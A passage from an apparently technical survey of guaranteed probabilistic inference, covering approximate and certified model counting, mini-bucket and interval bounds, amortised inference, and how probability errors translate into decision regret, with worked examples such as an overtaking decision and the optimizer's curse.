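| CSB, exact mode | Bit-vectors | 418 of 661 |
| CSB, approximate mode | Bit-vectors | 640 of 661 |
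| CDM, the earlier leading counter for mixed formulas | Mixed | 83 of 3,119 |
| pact | Mixed | 456 of 3,119 |

CSB took 368 seconds on average in approximate mode and 2,796 in exact mode, while SMTApproxMC took 5,974. Better engineering evidently matters a great deal, since CSB's exact mode solved almost four times as many problems as SMTApproxMC, the older approximate counter.

Pact's results differ by type of problem. About 2,900 of the 3,119 formulas contain no real or floating-point numbers. Of the 207 that do, pact solved 155 and CDM solved 71. Shaw and Meel also tried two versions of pact with constraints based on multiplication instead of parity, which seem more natural for integers. These versions solved only 33 and 40 problems, partly because pact's solver has special routines for parity.

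On 64 problems, pact's counts differed from the exact counts by 3% on average and 26% at most, although the guarantee allowed errors of up to 80%. Meel had found a similar average error of 4% for WeightMC. Such comparisons are possible only where an exact method can finish, so they cover the easier problems.

When a formula has continuous variables, pact counts the discrete assignments for which at least one setting of those variables satisfies it. If the formula describes attacks on a car's control system, pact can estimate how many discrete inputs allow an attack under at least one set of physical conditions, but not how likely those conditions are. A probability over continuous quantities requires an integral, which users can approximate by dividing each quantity into small steps and running a weighted counter such as WISH. The (ε, δ) guarantee then covers the sum over the steps, but not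 the error from approximating the integral by that sum.

### Certified counts

A guarantee proved for an algorithm can fail if the program that implements it contains mistakes. Tan and colleagues therefore built a version of ApproxMC that, for each run, writes a certificate that a separate program checks. They proved the (ε, δ) guarantee once in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that verifies every logical step by computer, and derived the checker from that proof.

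For each round, the certificate only has to let the checker confirm that m − 1 constraints leave at least as many solutions as the limit and that m constraints leave fewer. A list of solutions is enough to establish the first point. The second requires a list of the remaining solutions and a proof that there are no others. At δ = 0.2 there are nine rounds, so the certificate needs nine such proofs, however many times the counter called its solver while searching for m.

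Proofs in existing formats were very long because they expressed parity reasoning in ordinary clauses. The team added parity steps to the format, which made the proofs 30 times shorter on average. The counter produced certificates for 1,202 problems, and the checker verified 1,018 of them, compared with at most 623 using earlier formats. The other 184 checks ran out of time or memory. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting.

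The work uncovered several errors that neither users nor developers had noticed. The solver had a bug in its handling of parity constraints, which routine testing with random inputs had missed. The counter's random bits were slightly biased, and some random seeds sent it into an infinite loop. The published proof also lacked the condition that ε be at most 1, which one of its four bounds requires.

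A certified estimate can still fall outside the error bounds with probability up to δ. The checker confirms that the counter followed the algorithm correctly with the random bits it received, but it does not verify the source of those bits, and even a fair draw can give a bad estimate. The guarantee applies to a single run, so an agent must not rerun the counter with new random bits until it gets a convenient answer, even if every run has a valid certificate.

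*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) extends the certificates to formulas that contain a neural network with binary weights and activations. It reuses most of the Isabelle proof because the original theorem covers any type of formula that parity constraints can be added to.

Exact counts can have certificates too, and these involve no δ. *count-catcher* (2026) turns an exact count into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean without listing the solutions. This works only for formulas that an exact counter can finish counting. On the bit-vector benchmark above, CSB left 243 of the 661 problems unsolved in exact mode and 21 in approximate mode.

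## Deterministic bounds, and guarantees for learned inference

A counter based on random parity constraints can be wrong with probability δ, even when a checker has certified the run. Deterministic bounds remove this risk because they follow from an inequality rather than a random draw. But the interval may be too wide to use, and the user finds out only after computing it.

### The mini-bucket bound

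The simplest bounds of this kind concern the most probable assignment, known as the MAP assignment (for "maximum a posteriori"). An assignment's weight is a product of factors that each involve a few variables, so its logarithm is a sum of scores. Exact elimination removes the variables one at a time. To remove a variable, it merges all the factors that contain it into one table, and if these involve 30 other yes/no variables, the new table has a billion entries. Mini-bucket elimination instead splits the factors into clusters of at most z + 1 variables and maximises each cluster separately. Ihler, Flerova and colleagues (2012), in *Join-graph based cost-shifting schemes*, describe this as giving each cluster its own copy of the variable. The copies may take different values, so the result can only be too high:

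max (f + g) ≤ max f + max g.

Suppose two clusters share a yes/no variable B, and each contains one other variable. The table shows each cluster's best score for each value of B.

| Value of B | First cluster | Second cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| yes | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| chosen separately in each cluster | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The best assignment scores 8, but the bound is 11. Since the scores are natural logarithms, the bound on the weight is too high by a factor of e³, or about 20.

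Shifting scores between the clusters can tighten the bound. We can add any number λ(B) to the first cluster's scores and subtract the same number from the second's. The total for every complete assignment stays the same, so the sum of the two maxima is still an upper bound. Ihler and colleagues set λ to half the difference between the two clusters' best scores, which is −2 for "no" and +2 for "yes". Both clusters then have best scores of 3 for "no" and 4 for "yes", and the bound falls to 4 + 4 = 8, which is the exact answer. A bad choice of λ still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. With λ = 10 for "no" and 0 for "yes", the maxima are 15 and 6, and the bound is 21.

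When the clusters form a chain or a tree, the best shifts always make the bound exact. When there are loops, even the best shifts can leave the bound too high. Suppose each pair among three yes/no variables scores 1 if the two values differ. Three yes/no values cannot all differ from one another, so the best total is 2, but maximising each pair separately gives a bound of 3. Shifts cannot lower this bound. Each pair's maximum is at least its average score over the two settings where its values differ, and when we add these averages across the pairs, the shifts cancel and the total is 3. Putting all three variables in one cluster gives the exact answer. In general, a larger z tightens the bound but increases time and memory exponentially.

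The method also produces a complete assignment, whose score is a lower bound. *Mini-Bucket Heuristics for Improved Search* (2013) points out that the difference between the two bounds limits the error on that particular problem. Search programs use the upper bound to discard any partial assignment that cannot beat the best one found so far. A program of this type by Ihler and colleagues won every optimisation category of the PASCAL2 inference challenge. This pruning depends on every upper bound being valid, because one that is too low can make the search discard the best assignment.

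### Interval bounds for probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is ordinary code, possibly with loops, that makes random draws and includes statements that record observations. Each run has a weight that measures how well it fits the observations. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, replace each random draw with an interval and run the code on intervals. Each combination of intervals gives a range for the output and a range for the weight. The lower bound for an event counts only the combinations that certainly produce it, at their lowest weight, while the upper bound counts all those that might produce it, at their highest weight.

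Suppose a machine's failure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the machine fails on its first trial. A rate of u then has weight u. With four intervals of width 0.25, the total weight of rates above 0.5 is at least 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.3125 and at most 0.25 × (0.75 + 1) = 0.4375. For rates below 0.5, the limits are 0.0625 and 0.1875. The posterior probability that the rate is above 0.5 is therefore between 0.3125/(0.3125 + 0.1875) = 0.625 and 0.4375/(0.4375 + 0.0625) = 0.875. The exact value is 0.75. Eight intervals narrow the range to between 0.6875 and 0.8125.

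With ten draws instead of one, eight intervals per draw make about a billion combinations, and this growth limits the method in practice. GuBPI, Beutner and colleagues' tool, took 39 seconds to bound a one-dimensional mixture model and four hours for the two-dimensional version. Programs with many branches are also difficult, because the tool analyses each path separately. Interval arithmetic loses information when a value occurs twice. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it places x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, although x − x is always 0. If the weight has no maximum, the upper bound can be infinite.

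On smaller problems the intervals can be tight. In 15 of 18 test queries without observations, GuBPI's interval was at most 0.0004 wide. Its widest interval was 0.87 to 0.97, compared with 0.44 to 3.10 from an earlier tool. The researchers noted that the two tools' intervals contradicted each other on three queries, so at least one tool was wrong. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. As with the counters in the previous section, a bound that is valid in theory still depends on correct code.

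Bounds that are slow to compute can still be useful for checking a faster method. In one example, a lost pedestrian starts up to 3 km from home and takes random steps of up to 1 km in either direction until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 km, with a small measurement error, and the task is to infer the starting point. Two standard samplers gave clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds that ruled out the output of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method, as implemented in the software Pyro. A statistical test of the same sampler would have taken more than 300 hours. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) report in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* that the error probably arose because Pyro's implementation seems to assume that every run makes the same number of draws.

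### What remains inside a loop

Zaiser and colleagues bound discrete programs by following each loop for a fixed number of rounds and tracking the probability that it is still running. In their example, someone throws a die until it shows 6, and the goal is to find the probability that there was only one throw, given that every throw was even.

Each throw ends the game with probability 1/6, is odd with probability 1/2, and otherwise leads to another throw. After two throws, the program has rejected the run for an odd throw with probability 2/3, finished after one throw with probability 1/6, finished after two with probability 1/18, and is still in the loop with probability 1/9. The probability of finishing after one throw is therefore between 1/6 and 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18, and the probability of no odd throw is between 2/9 and 1/3. Dividing each bound on the first probability by the opposite bound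 on the second gives a posterior between 1/2 and 5/4. The upper bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

This division makes the upper bound looser than necessary, because it counts the remaining 1/9 as a success in the numerator and as a rejection in the denominator. Counting it as a success in both places lowers the upper bound to (5/18)/(6/18) = 5/6. Running more rounds tightens the bounds much more. After ten throws, only 1/59,049 of the probability remains in the loop, and even the cruder formula puts the answer, which is exactly 2/3, between 0.6666 and 0.6668. The bounds converge like this for any program that terminates with probability 1.

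Bounding an expected value is harder. If the agent loses one unit per throw, even a remaining probability of 1/59,049 could belong to runs that last a billion more throws, and these would dominate the expected loss. Zaiser and colleagues therefore developed a second method, which looks for a distribution that covers the starting state and that each round of the loop shrinks to at most c times its previous size, for some c below 1. Adding up the rounds gives a geometric series, so the total is at most 1/(1 − c) times the part that leaves the loop in one round.

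For a program that counts heads before the first tail, this method bounds the expected count by 11.09, although the true value is 1. Unrolling the first few iterations of the loop tightens the bound. Some programs have no finite bound, such as one that doubles a number after every head, because the number's expected value is infinite. If an agent's loss can grow this fast, no inference method can give a finite bound on its expected loss.

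### Average accuracy and single queries

These methods start again for each query. Amortised inference does most of the computation once, by training a neural network on simulated cases so that it can answer new queries in milliseconds. Training minimises a loss that is lowest when the network outputs the true posterior. The amount by which the network's loss exceeds this minimum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the network's output, averaged over the simulated cases.

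A low average divergence does not guarantee a low divergence on every query. An average of 0.001 is compatible with a divergence of 0.1 on one query in a hundred, and for that query Pinsker's inequality allows a probability to be off by as much as 0.22. If dangerous situations are rare in training, a neural estimate of harm may be accurate on average and still fail in those situations.

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) tested networks that read a whole dataset and return predictions in one pass. They compared these with predictions from 24 MCMC chains per task. The gap was small on average and occurred mainly at dataset sizes that were rare in training. This is good evidence of typical accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that any single answer is accurate, because MCMC itself has no error bound after a finite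 time.

Even an MCMC reference is infeasible for the training data that current large models use. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore compared networks trained independently with the same settings, and found that some disagreement remained even in larger models. They also proved that the average error of several networks equals the error of their averaged prediction plus a term that depends on how much they disagree. Averaging removes the second term, and it consistently improved predictions in their tests. But comparing the networks cannot reveal an error they all share, so their agreement does not guarantee that they are accurate.

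### How a rare error can trap a sampler

An apparent compromise is to use a network for only part of the inference. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's parameters into blocks and updates them in turn. A network draws new values for the difficult blocks, given the current values of the others, and conventional methods update the rest. One pass through all the blocks is called a sweep. If every network were exact, the sampler would preserve the correct posterior.

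Let D be the divergence of the network updates from the exact ones, averaged over the true posterior and summed over the blocks. Stevenson and colleagues prove that if the sampler starts from the true posterior, then after t sweeps every probability is within √(tD/2) of its correct value. With D = 10⁻⁶, the error is at most 0.007 after 100 sweeps and 0.07 after 10,000, but after two million sweeps the bound is 1 and no longer informative. A real run cannot start from the true posterior, which is what the sampler is used to approximate, so it needs many sweeps to remove the effect of its starting point. D also depends on the observed data, and a small training error does not ensure that D is small.

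Their second, more worrying result is that the sampler's long-run distribution can be almost entirely wrong, however small D is. For example, suppose a machine has a fault with probability two in a million, half of all faults cause a leak, and nothing else causes one. The sampler alternates between drawing "leak or no leak" given the fault status and drawing "fault or no fault" given the leak status. The second step is exact. The network that performs the first step is exact when there is no fault, but given a fault it draws "no leak" only once in a billion times.

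The sampler moves from "no fault" to "fault" about once in a million sweeps. The network then draws "leak", which makes a fault certain, and these two steps repeat for about a billion sweeps. In the long run the sampler spends 99.9% of its time in the fault state, whose true probability is 0.000002. Yet D is only about 0.00002, because the network's error occurs in a state that has almost no probability under the true posterior. Some related methods avoid the problem by accepting or rejecting each network draw in a way that restores the correct long-run distribution, but this test requires probabilities that many simulators cannot compute.

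In practice the method did much better than this worst case. Stevenson and colleagues applied it to a model of school mathematics results with 21,757 parameters, for which exact updates were also available. A classifier trained to tell the two samplers apart was right 50.8% of the time on the main population-level parameters, which is close to chance, and 76.4% of the time on all the parameters together, so some differences remained. In a model of bicycle hire, compared on 200 of the 1,427 stations, average values of the main parameters differed from those of a standard sampler by at most 0.26 posterior standard deviations. The trap did not occur in either test, but it could still occur on another dataset.

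### Neural Dual Bounds

A neural network can also tighten a bound without being able to invalidate it. In *Neural Dual Bounds*, Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) train a network to choose the cost shifts in a mini-bucket bound. For each pair of neighbouring clusters and each setting of their shared variables, the network outputs one number, which a fixed rule adds to one cluster and subtracts from the other. Whatever the network outputs, the total score of every complete assignment is unchanged, so the sum of the clusters' maxima is always a valid upper bound, though a bad network can make it looser. By contrast, when a network predicts the bound directly, calibration on held-out data can make violations rarer but does not eliminate them.

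Training needs no correct answers, because the network learns to lower the bound. Training replaces the maximum with a smooth function that is never below it, so the training objective is also an upper bound. The predicted shifts are then the starting point for join-graph linear programming (JGLP), the method of Ihler and colleagues that repeatedly balances neighbouring clusters.

Vyas and colleagues tried to produce an invalid bound. They used trained and untrained networks, reversed and enlarged the trained network's shifts, and tried random noise and extreme values. All 7,990 of these bounds stayed above the lowest value that the cost shifts can reach, which a separate solver had calculated. With no shifts, rounding errors put 53 bounds below that value, by at most about one part in eight billion. A strict certificate would have to allow for such rounding.

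They tested the network on 15 models from a 2022 inference competition, with about 100 sets of observations each. The table gives the average gap to the best bound that shifting can reach, in natural-log units, after 10 and 100 passes of JGLP.

| Model | 10 passes, ordinary start | 10 passes, neural start | 100 passes, ordinary start | 100 passes, neural start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network BN_12 | 0.525 | 0.304 | 0.065 | 0.042 |
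| Image model Seg_16 | 1.88 | 0.381 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| Grid model Grids_26 | 2.70 | 2.71 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Harder 20 × 20 grid | 14.39 | 12.43 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

After ten passes, the neural start had a smaller average gap on 12 of the 15 models and a very slightly larger one on the other three. Before any passes, its bound was looser on average for five models. Both starting bounds are valid, so a user can compute both and keep the lower one. The prediction takes less than 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 to 131 milliseconds for one JGLP pass, so it reduces total time if it saves a single pass.

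The paper's headline claim of a bound up to six orders of magnitude tighter probably reflects an error in an earlier evaluation, where a faulty stopping rule ended 250 of 1,498 ordinary runs too early but none of the neural ones. In the corrected results, the largest improvement in an average gap is about 55-fold, for Seg_16 after 100 passes.

The network gives no benefit when the mini-bucket bound is already as low as shifting can make it, as on some grids in a larger set of tests. Its advantage also fades as JGLP runs longer, because JGLP approaches the same optimum from either starting point. Changing the model's structure, or even just the cluster size, requires training a new network. On a version of the problem with added constraints, reusing the shifts from the previous step worked about as well as the neural method on Bayesian networks, but far worse on grids and image models.

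A small gap in the table does not mean that the bound is close to the true maximum. In the example with three variables that cannot all differ, the gap to the best possible shift would be 0, but the bound would be 3 and the true maximum 2.

More importantly for decisions, these bounds apply to the most probable assignment, not to the probability of an event. In the rain model, the heaviest assignment with wet grass has weight 0.1584 if it rained and 0.288 if it did not. The sprinkler is the only other variable, so the total weight in each case is at most twice the heaviest. This shows only that the probability of rain lies between 0.22 and 0.52. The agent should carry the umbrella if the probability is above 0.25, so even knowing the heaviest assignments exactly does not settle the choice. With 20 other yes/no variables instead of one, the factor of 2 would grow to about a million.

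Sums have a similar inequality. If f and g are never negative, the sum of f × g over all assignments is at most the sum of f times the maximum of g. With the probabilities of rain and sprinkler as f and the chance of wet grass as g, this gives an upper bound of 0.99 on the probability of wet grass, whose true value is 0.448. Multiplying f and dividing g by the same positive function leaves their product unchanged, so a network could choose that function and the bound would still hold. However, Vyas and colleagues tested only maxima, and bounding a conditional probability would also require a lower bound.

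## How an error in a probability becomes an error in a decision

The bounds of 0.22 and 0.52 on the probability of rain did not settle whether to take the umbrella, because the break-even probability, 0.25, lies between them. Bounds of 0.3 and 0.9 would have settled it, even though they are twice as far apart, because both are above 0.25. The accuracy an estimate needs therefore depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose.

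### Two bounds on regret

Suppose an agent estimates the expected utility of every action, with an additive error of at most ε each time, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Let u be the true expected utility, û the estimate, a* the best action and â the chosen one. Then

u(a*) ≤ û(a*) + ε ≤ û(â) + ε ≤ u(â) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because â has the highest estimate. The regret is therefore at most 2ε. No smaller limit holds in general, because if two actions are worth 1 and 1 − 2ε and both are estimated at 1 − ε, the agent may pick the worse one. If there are only two actions and the agent knows the value of one exactly, the limit drops to ε.

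The proof requires every estimate to be accurate at the same time, so the 2ε limit can fail with probability as high as the sum of the estimates' failure probabilities. With very large action sets, the agent may also be unable to find the action with the highest estimate. The gap between that estimate and the estimate of the action it chooses is then added to the 2ε.

For multiplicative error, suppose that no utility is negative and that each estimate lies between u/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)u. The same three steps give

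u(a*) ≤ (1 + ε)û(a*) ≤ (1 + ε)û(â) ≤ (1 + ε)²u(â).

With ε = 0.1, the chosen action is worth at least 1/1.21, or 83%, of the best one. The argument also works when the agent minimises a loss. In the umbrella example, the mistaken rain probability of 0.2 was too low by a factor of 1.79. The agent knew the loss from carrying the umbrella exactly, so only one factor of 1.79 applies. Its loss could therefore be at most 1.79 times the smallest possible, and was actually 1.43 times.

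The factor result does not hold when an action has both gains and losses. An action with an expected gain of 100 and an expected loss of 99 has a net value of 1. If the agent knows each part within a factor of 1.1, its estimate of the difference can be anything from −18 to 20, so even the sign is uncertain. An additive guarantee still holds. The error in the difference is at most ε times the sum of the gain and the loss, here 0.1 × 199 = 19.9, and the 2ε result applies with this bound in place of ε.

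### An overtaking decision

Ermon told Future of Life Institute that mistaking a 0.1 chance of another car cutting in for 0.01 might lead to a fatal decision. Whether it does depends on the payoffs. Suppose that overtaking safely gains 1, a collision costs 50 and yielding scores 0, and that the cars collide whenever the other one cuts in. If this has probability p, overtaking is worth

(1 − p) − 50p = 1 − 51p.

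At p = 0.1, the expected gain from overtaking instead of yielding is −4.1, but with the mistaken estimate of 0.01 it appears to be +0.49. The agent therefore overtakes, and its regret is 4.1. The break-even point is p = 1/51, or about 0.0196. Overestimating p as 0.5 would have done no harm, because 0.1 and 0.5 are both above the break-even point, so the agent would yield in either case.

Adding 50 to every utility would make them all non-negative, but the factor result would then permit the dangerous action. Yielding would be worth 50 and overtaking at p = 0.1 would be worth 45.9, a ratio of 1.09, which is well within the factor of 1.21 that ε = 0.1 allows. The additive result is safer to use here because adding a constant to every utility does not change it.

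An estimate of 0.01 is below the break-even point, but with a factor-2 guarantee, p could be as high as 0.02. Overtaking would then be worth −0.02, so the estimate is slightly too high to certify overtaking. The table shows how low an estimate must be under other guarantees.

| Guarantee on the collision probability | Estimate must be below |
|---|---|
| Additive error of 0.001 | 0.0186 |
| Additive error of 0.01 | 0.0096 |
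| Factor 1.21 (a ratio of two counts with ε = 0.1) | 0.0162 |
| Factor 2 | 0.0098 |
| Factor 3.24 (a ratio of two counts with ε = 0.8) | 0.0061 |
| Factor 16 (a single sum from WISH) | 0.0012 |
| Factor 256 (a ratio of two such sums) | 0.00008 |

The table applies the general rule of acting only if the upper bound on the probability of harm is below the break-even point. Let U be an upper bound on p that fails with probability at most δ. If the agent overtakes when p is above 1/51, then U was below 1/51 and therefore below p, so the bound failed. Whenever overtaking is the wrong choice, the agent therefore overtakes with probability at most δ, and its expected regret is at most 50δ.

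Under this rule, the agent sometimes yields when it could have overtaken. With a factor-2 guarantee, it may yield whenever p is above a quarter of the break-even point, and it loses at most 0.75 by doing so. Comparing the estimate itself with 1/51 would treat both mistakes alike, although wrongly overtaking can lose 50 and wrongly yielding can lose at most 1.

δ limits the share of dangerous situations in which the agent overtakes, which is different from the share of its overtakings that are dangerous. Suppose that 999,000 of a million situations are dangerous, δ is 0.001, and the agent correctly overtakes in all 1,000 safe ones. It may also overtake in about 999 dangerous ones, so half of its overtakings would be mistakes.

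### Rare and costly events

By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(200)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 2.65 million, independent samples guarantee an additive error of at most 0.001 with 99% confidence. In the overtaking example, this keeps the error in utility to at most 0.051. If a collision reduced utility by a million instead of 50, guaranteeing the same accuracy in utility would take about 10¹⁵ samples, because the number of samples grows with the square of the loss.

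Certifying that a risk is below the break-even point can take far fewer simulations than measuring it. If p were 1/51 or more, the chance of 233 simulated overtakings in a row without a collision would be less than 1%. An agent that fixes this number in advance and overtakes only if all 233 simulations are free of collisions therefore meets the rule with δ = 0.01. For a collision with a loss of a million, it needs about 4.6 million collision-free simulations instead of 10¹⁵. The test reliably passes a safe manoeuvre only when the true risk is far below the break-even point. At p = 0.0001 the manoeuvre passes 98% of the time, but at p = 0.01, which is still below the break-even point, it passes only 10% of the time.

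All these figures assume independent samples from the posterior, and drawing those may be as hard as the original problem. If the observations have a probability of one in a trillion, plain simulation would need about 2.65 × 10¹⁸ runs to produce 2.65 million matching samples. Random walks and parity constraints can avoid the need for so many runs, but the guarantee then depends on knowing the walk's mixing time or, with parity constraints, on the solver finishing.

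### From distances between distributions to regret

Many approximate methods return a whole distribution instead of one probability. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, replacing the true posterior P with an approximation Q changes each expected utility by at most TV, so by the 2ε result the regret is at most 2TV. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* and stress that a small distance ensures a small regret, but a large distance may leave the decision unchanged. For example, if an event has probability 0.9 and the approximation gives 0.6, the distance is 0.3 and the bound allows a regret of 0.6, but an agent that only has to bet on the more likely outcome makes the right bet with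 either probability.

Variational methods minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rather than TV. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so regret is at most √(2KL) for utilities between 0 and 1. For utilities that span a range R, the TV and KL bounds on regret are both multiplied by R. In the overtaking example, R is 51 and TV is 0.09, so the TV bound is 9.2. The KL divergence from the approximation to the truth is 0.071, so the KL bound is 19.3. The actual regret is 4.1.

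Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.05 in this way requires certifying that the divergence is below about 5 × 10⁻⁷. For a variational method, the divergence equals the logarithm of the total weight W(E) minus the method's lower bound on that logarithm. Certifying it therefore requires an upper bound on W(E), accurate here to about one part in two million. If the upper bound is 10% too high, the certified limit on the divergence is at least 0.095, which allows a regret of 22.

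A bound is also useless if it covers a variable other than the one the decision depends on. Zhang and colleagues study systems that predict each item separately but act on a group, such as a recommender that shows a list of films only if enough of them are likely to please the user. Suppose that each of 100 items succeeds with probability 0.9 in a good batch and 0.2 in a bad one, and that 30% of batches are good. Each item's overall probability of success is then 0.41. A system that predicts this exactly but treats the items as independent calculates a probability of about 0.04 that at least half succeed. The true probability is 0.3, because the items in a batch tend to succeed or fail together. With 1,000 items, the calculated probability is practically zero, while the true one is still 0.3.

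In tests on two sets of film ratings, Zhang and colleagues kept the shared uncertainty until after computing the group outcome. In the cases their diagnostic identified as most affected, average utility rose from 0.696 to 0.723 on one set and from 0.691 to 0.715 on the other. Over all users the gain was only 0.006 to 0.012, because most decisions were too far from the threshold for the error to affect them.

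Overall measures of accuracy are even weaker guides to regret. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, cites tornado forecasts from 1884 that were right 96.6% of the time, when forecasting "no tornado" every day would have been right 98.2% of the time. He then calculates the largest regret that a reported correlation allows when a developer uses simulated results to choose the best robot policy for each task. With 15 or more policies, a correlation of 0.9 does not rule out even the largest possible loss. None of 51 correlations from 11 robotics papers guaranteed a policy with a success rate within five percentage points of the best. The highest, 0.995, still allowed a loss of 14.4 points. These are worst cases over all simulators with the same correlation, so a typical loss may be much smaller.

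Viola gets tighter limits from a statistic based on the pairs of policies that the simulator ranks wrongly. For each policy on each task, the statistic takes the largest real difference among the wrongly ranked pairs that include that policy, then averages these values over all policies and tasks. With K policies, regret per task is at most K times this average. But because the statistic compares policies only within each task, it can be zero even when the simulator recommends the worst policy for use on all tasks.

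### Approximations made for one decision

A general measure of distance can be a poor guide to regret, so it might be better to design an approximation for the decision it will be used to make. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, measure the distance from P to Q by the regret, which is the extra expected loss, under P, of the action with the lowest expected loss under Q. This distance is the KL divergence when the action is to report a distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that distribution gave to the actual outcome.

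In their main example, an operator must decide whether to shut down a nuclear plant whose temperature is uncertain. The posterior P has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical point, and the operator approximates it with a single bell curve Q. Minimising the divergence from Q to P fits the large peak and ignores the small one. Minimising the divergence from P to Q matches the overall mean and variance but still underestimates the chance of overheating. With either approximation, the operator keeps the plant running, when using the true posterior would lead them to shut it down. A third curve fits the posterior badly as a whole but gives high temperatures enough probability for the operator to make the right decision.

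Finding this third curve seems to require the true expected losses, which the operator cannot compute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that first converts losses to positive utilities by subtracting them from a constant M, then alternates between two steps. It fits Q to the posterior reweighted by the current action's utility, then chooses the action with the highest average log-utility under Q. In their classification experiments, the method did better than standard inference, especially when one kind of mistake had a much larger loss than the other.

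However, the algorithm can settle on the wrong action. In the overtaking example with p = 0.1 and M = 51, overtaking has utility 52 without a collision and 1 with one, while yielding always has utility 51. If the algorithm starts from overtaking, the reweighting lowers the collision probability to 0.1/46.9, or about 0.002. The average log-utility is then 3.943 for overtaking and 3.932 for yielding, so the algorithm stays with overtaking. With M = 1,000 it switches to yielding. As M grows further, the method approaches ordinary variational inference. It therefore does not bound regret, even in a problem with two outcomes and exact arithmetic.

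Later methods applied the same idea to other kinds of approximation. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) adapts expectation propagation, an alternative to variational inference. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) corrects a network's predictions after they are made, whichever method produced them. An approximation tuned to one set of payoffs may be poor for another, so an agent whose payoffs change would have to repeat the tuning.

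Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, asks instead how far an approximation Q would have to move to change the decision. He calls Q ε-adequate if the action it leads to has regret at most ε under P. The repair radius of an inadequate Q is the smallest KL divergence from Q to a distribution that leads to an acceptable action, and the failure radius of an adequate Q is the smallest KL divergence from Q to one that leads to an unacceptable action.

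For a guess between two classes with equal costs, the decision changes at probability 1/2. If Q gives probability q to one class, the radius in either case is

kl(1/2, q) = ½ ln(1/(2q)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1 − q))),

which is 0.020 for q = 0.6. The same calculation works for overtaking with 1/51 in place of 1/2. From an estimate of 0.01, the break-even point is at a divergence of only 0.0036, while the true probability of 0.1 is at a divergence of 0.144. Correcting the decision therefore takes about a fortieth of the change needed to correct the probability.

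Such a radius can also serve as a certificate. If an agent knew that the true posterior was within 0.0036 of its estimate, with the divergence measured in the same direction, the true probability would have to be below 1/51 and overtaking would have no regret. The Pinsker bound would still allow a regret of 4.4. The radius alone does not tell the agent whether its decision is right, because that depends on which side of the break-even point the true probability lies. The certificate also needs the divergence from P to Q, but variational methods minimise the divergence from Q to P.

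Plummer gives an example in which the approximation with the smaller divergence is worse for one of two decisions. Four variables form two pairs, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.35. The decision is to estimate a quantity that depends on the correlation within one pair, and the regret is the squared error.

| Approximation | KL divergence from the true posterior | Regret, first pair | Regret, second pair |
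|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the 0.70 correlation | 0.074 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| Keeps only the 0.35 correlation | 0.624 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Treats all four as independent | 0.698 | 0.49 | 0.1225 |

A user who needs only the second quantity should prefer the approximation that is more than eight times as far from the posterior.

When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a speed, Plummer takes the directions in which an error could shift it and ranks them by the regret they cause per unit of divergence. If this rate is γ in some direction and the divergence is at most ρ, ignoring that direction causes regret of at most about γρ, so an approximation can leave it out when γρ is below the tolerable regret. The analysis holds for small errors and smooth losses. It assumes that the user knows the rates, but estimating them for an intractable posterior is a separate problem.

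### Why the action that looks best tends to disappoint

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is usually too high, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in their 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Their simplest case has three options, all worth 0, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. They also report that with 30 such options, the average excess is about two standard deviations.

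The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ. The table uses the figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced results from a faulty simulation. The original paper gave an average overestimate of only 0.22 for a spacing of 1.

| Spacing between the three true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Probability of choosing the best |
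|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Overestimation and regret are different. With a spacing of 0, every option is equally good, so the agent has no regret, but it still overestimates its chosen option by 0.85 on average. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes the same distinction and says the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate of value, not in the choice. *Valuing Winners* links overestimation and regret with an identity: the overestimate of the chosen option equals its regret plus the amount by which its estimate exceeds the best option's true value. If the estimates are unbiased, this excess is at least zero on average, because the chosen option has the highest estimate, and the best option's estimate equals its true value on average. Average regret is therefore no larger than the average overestimate.

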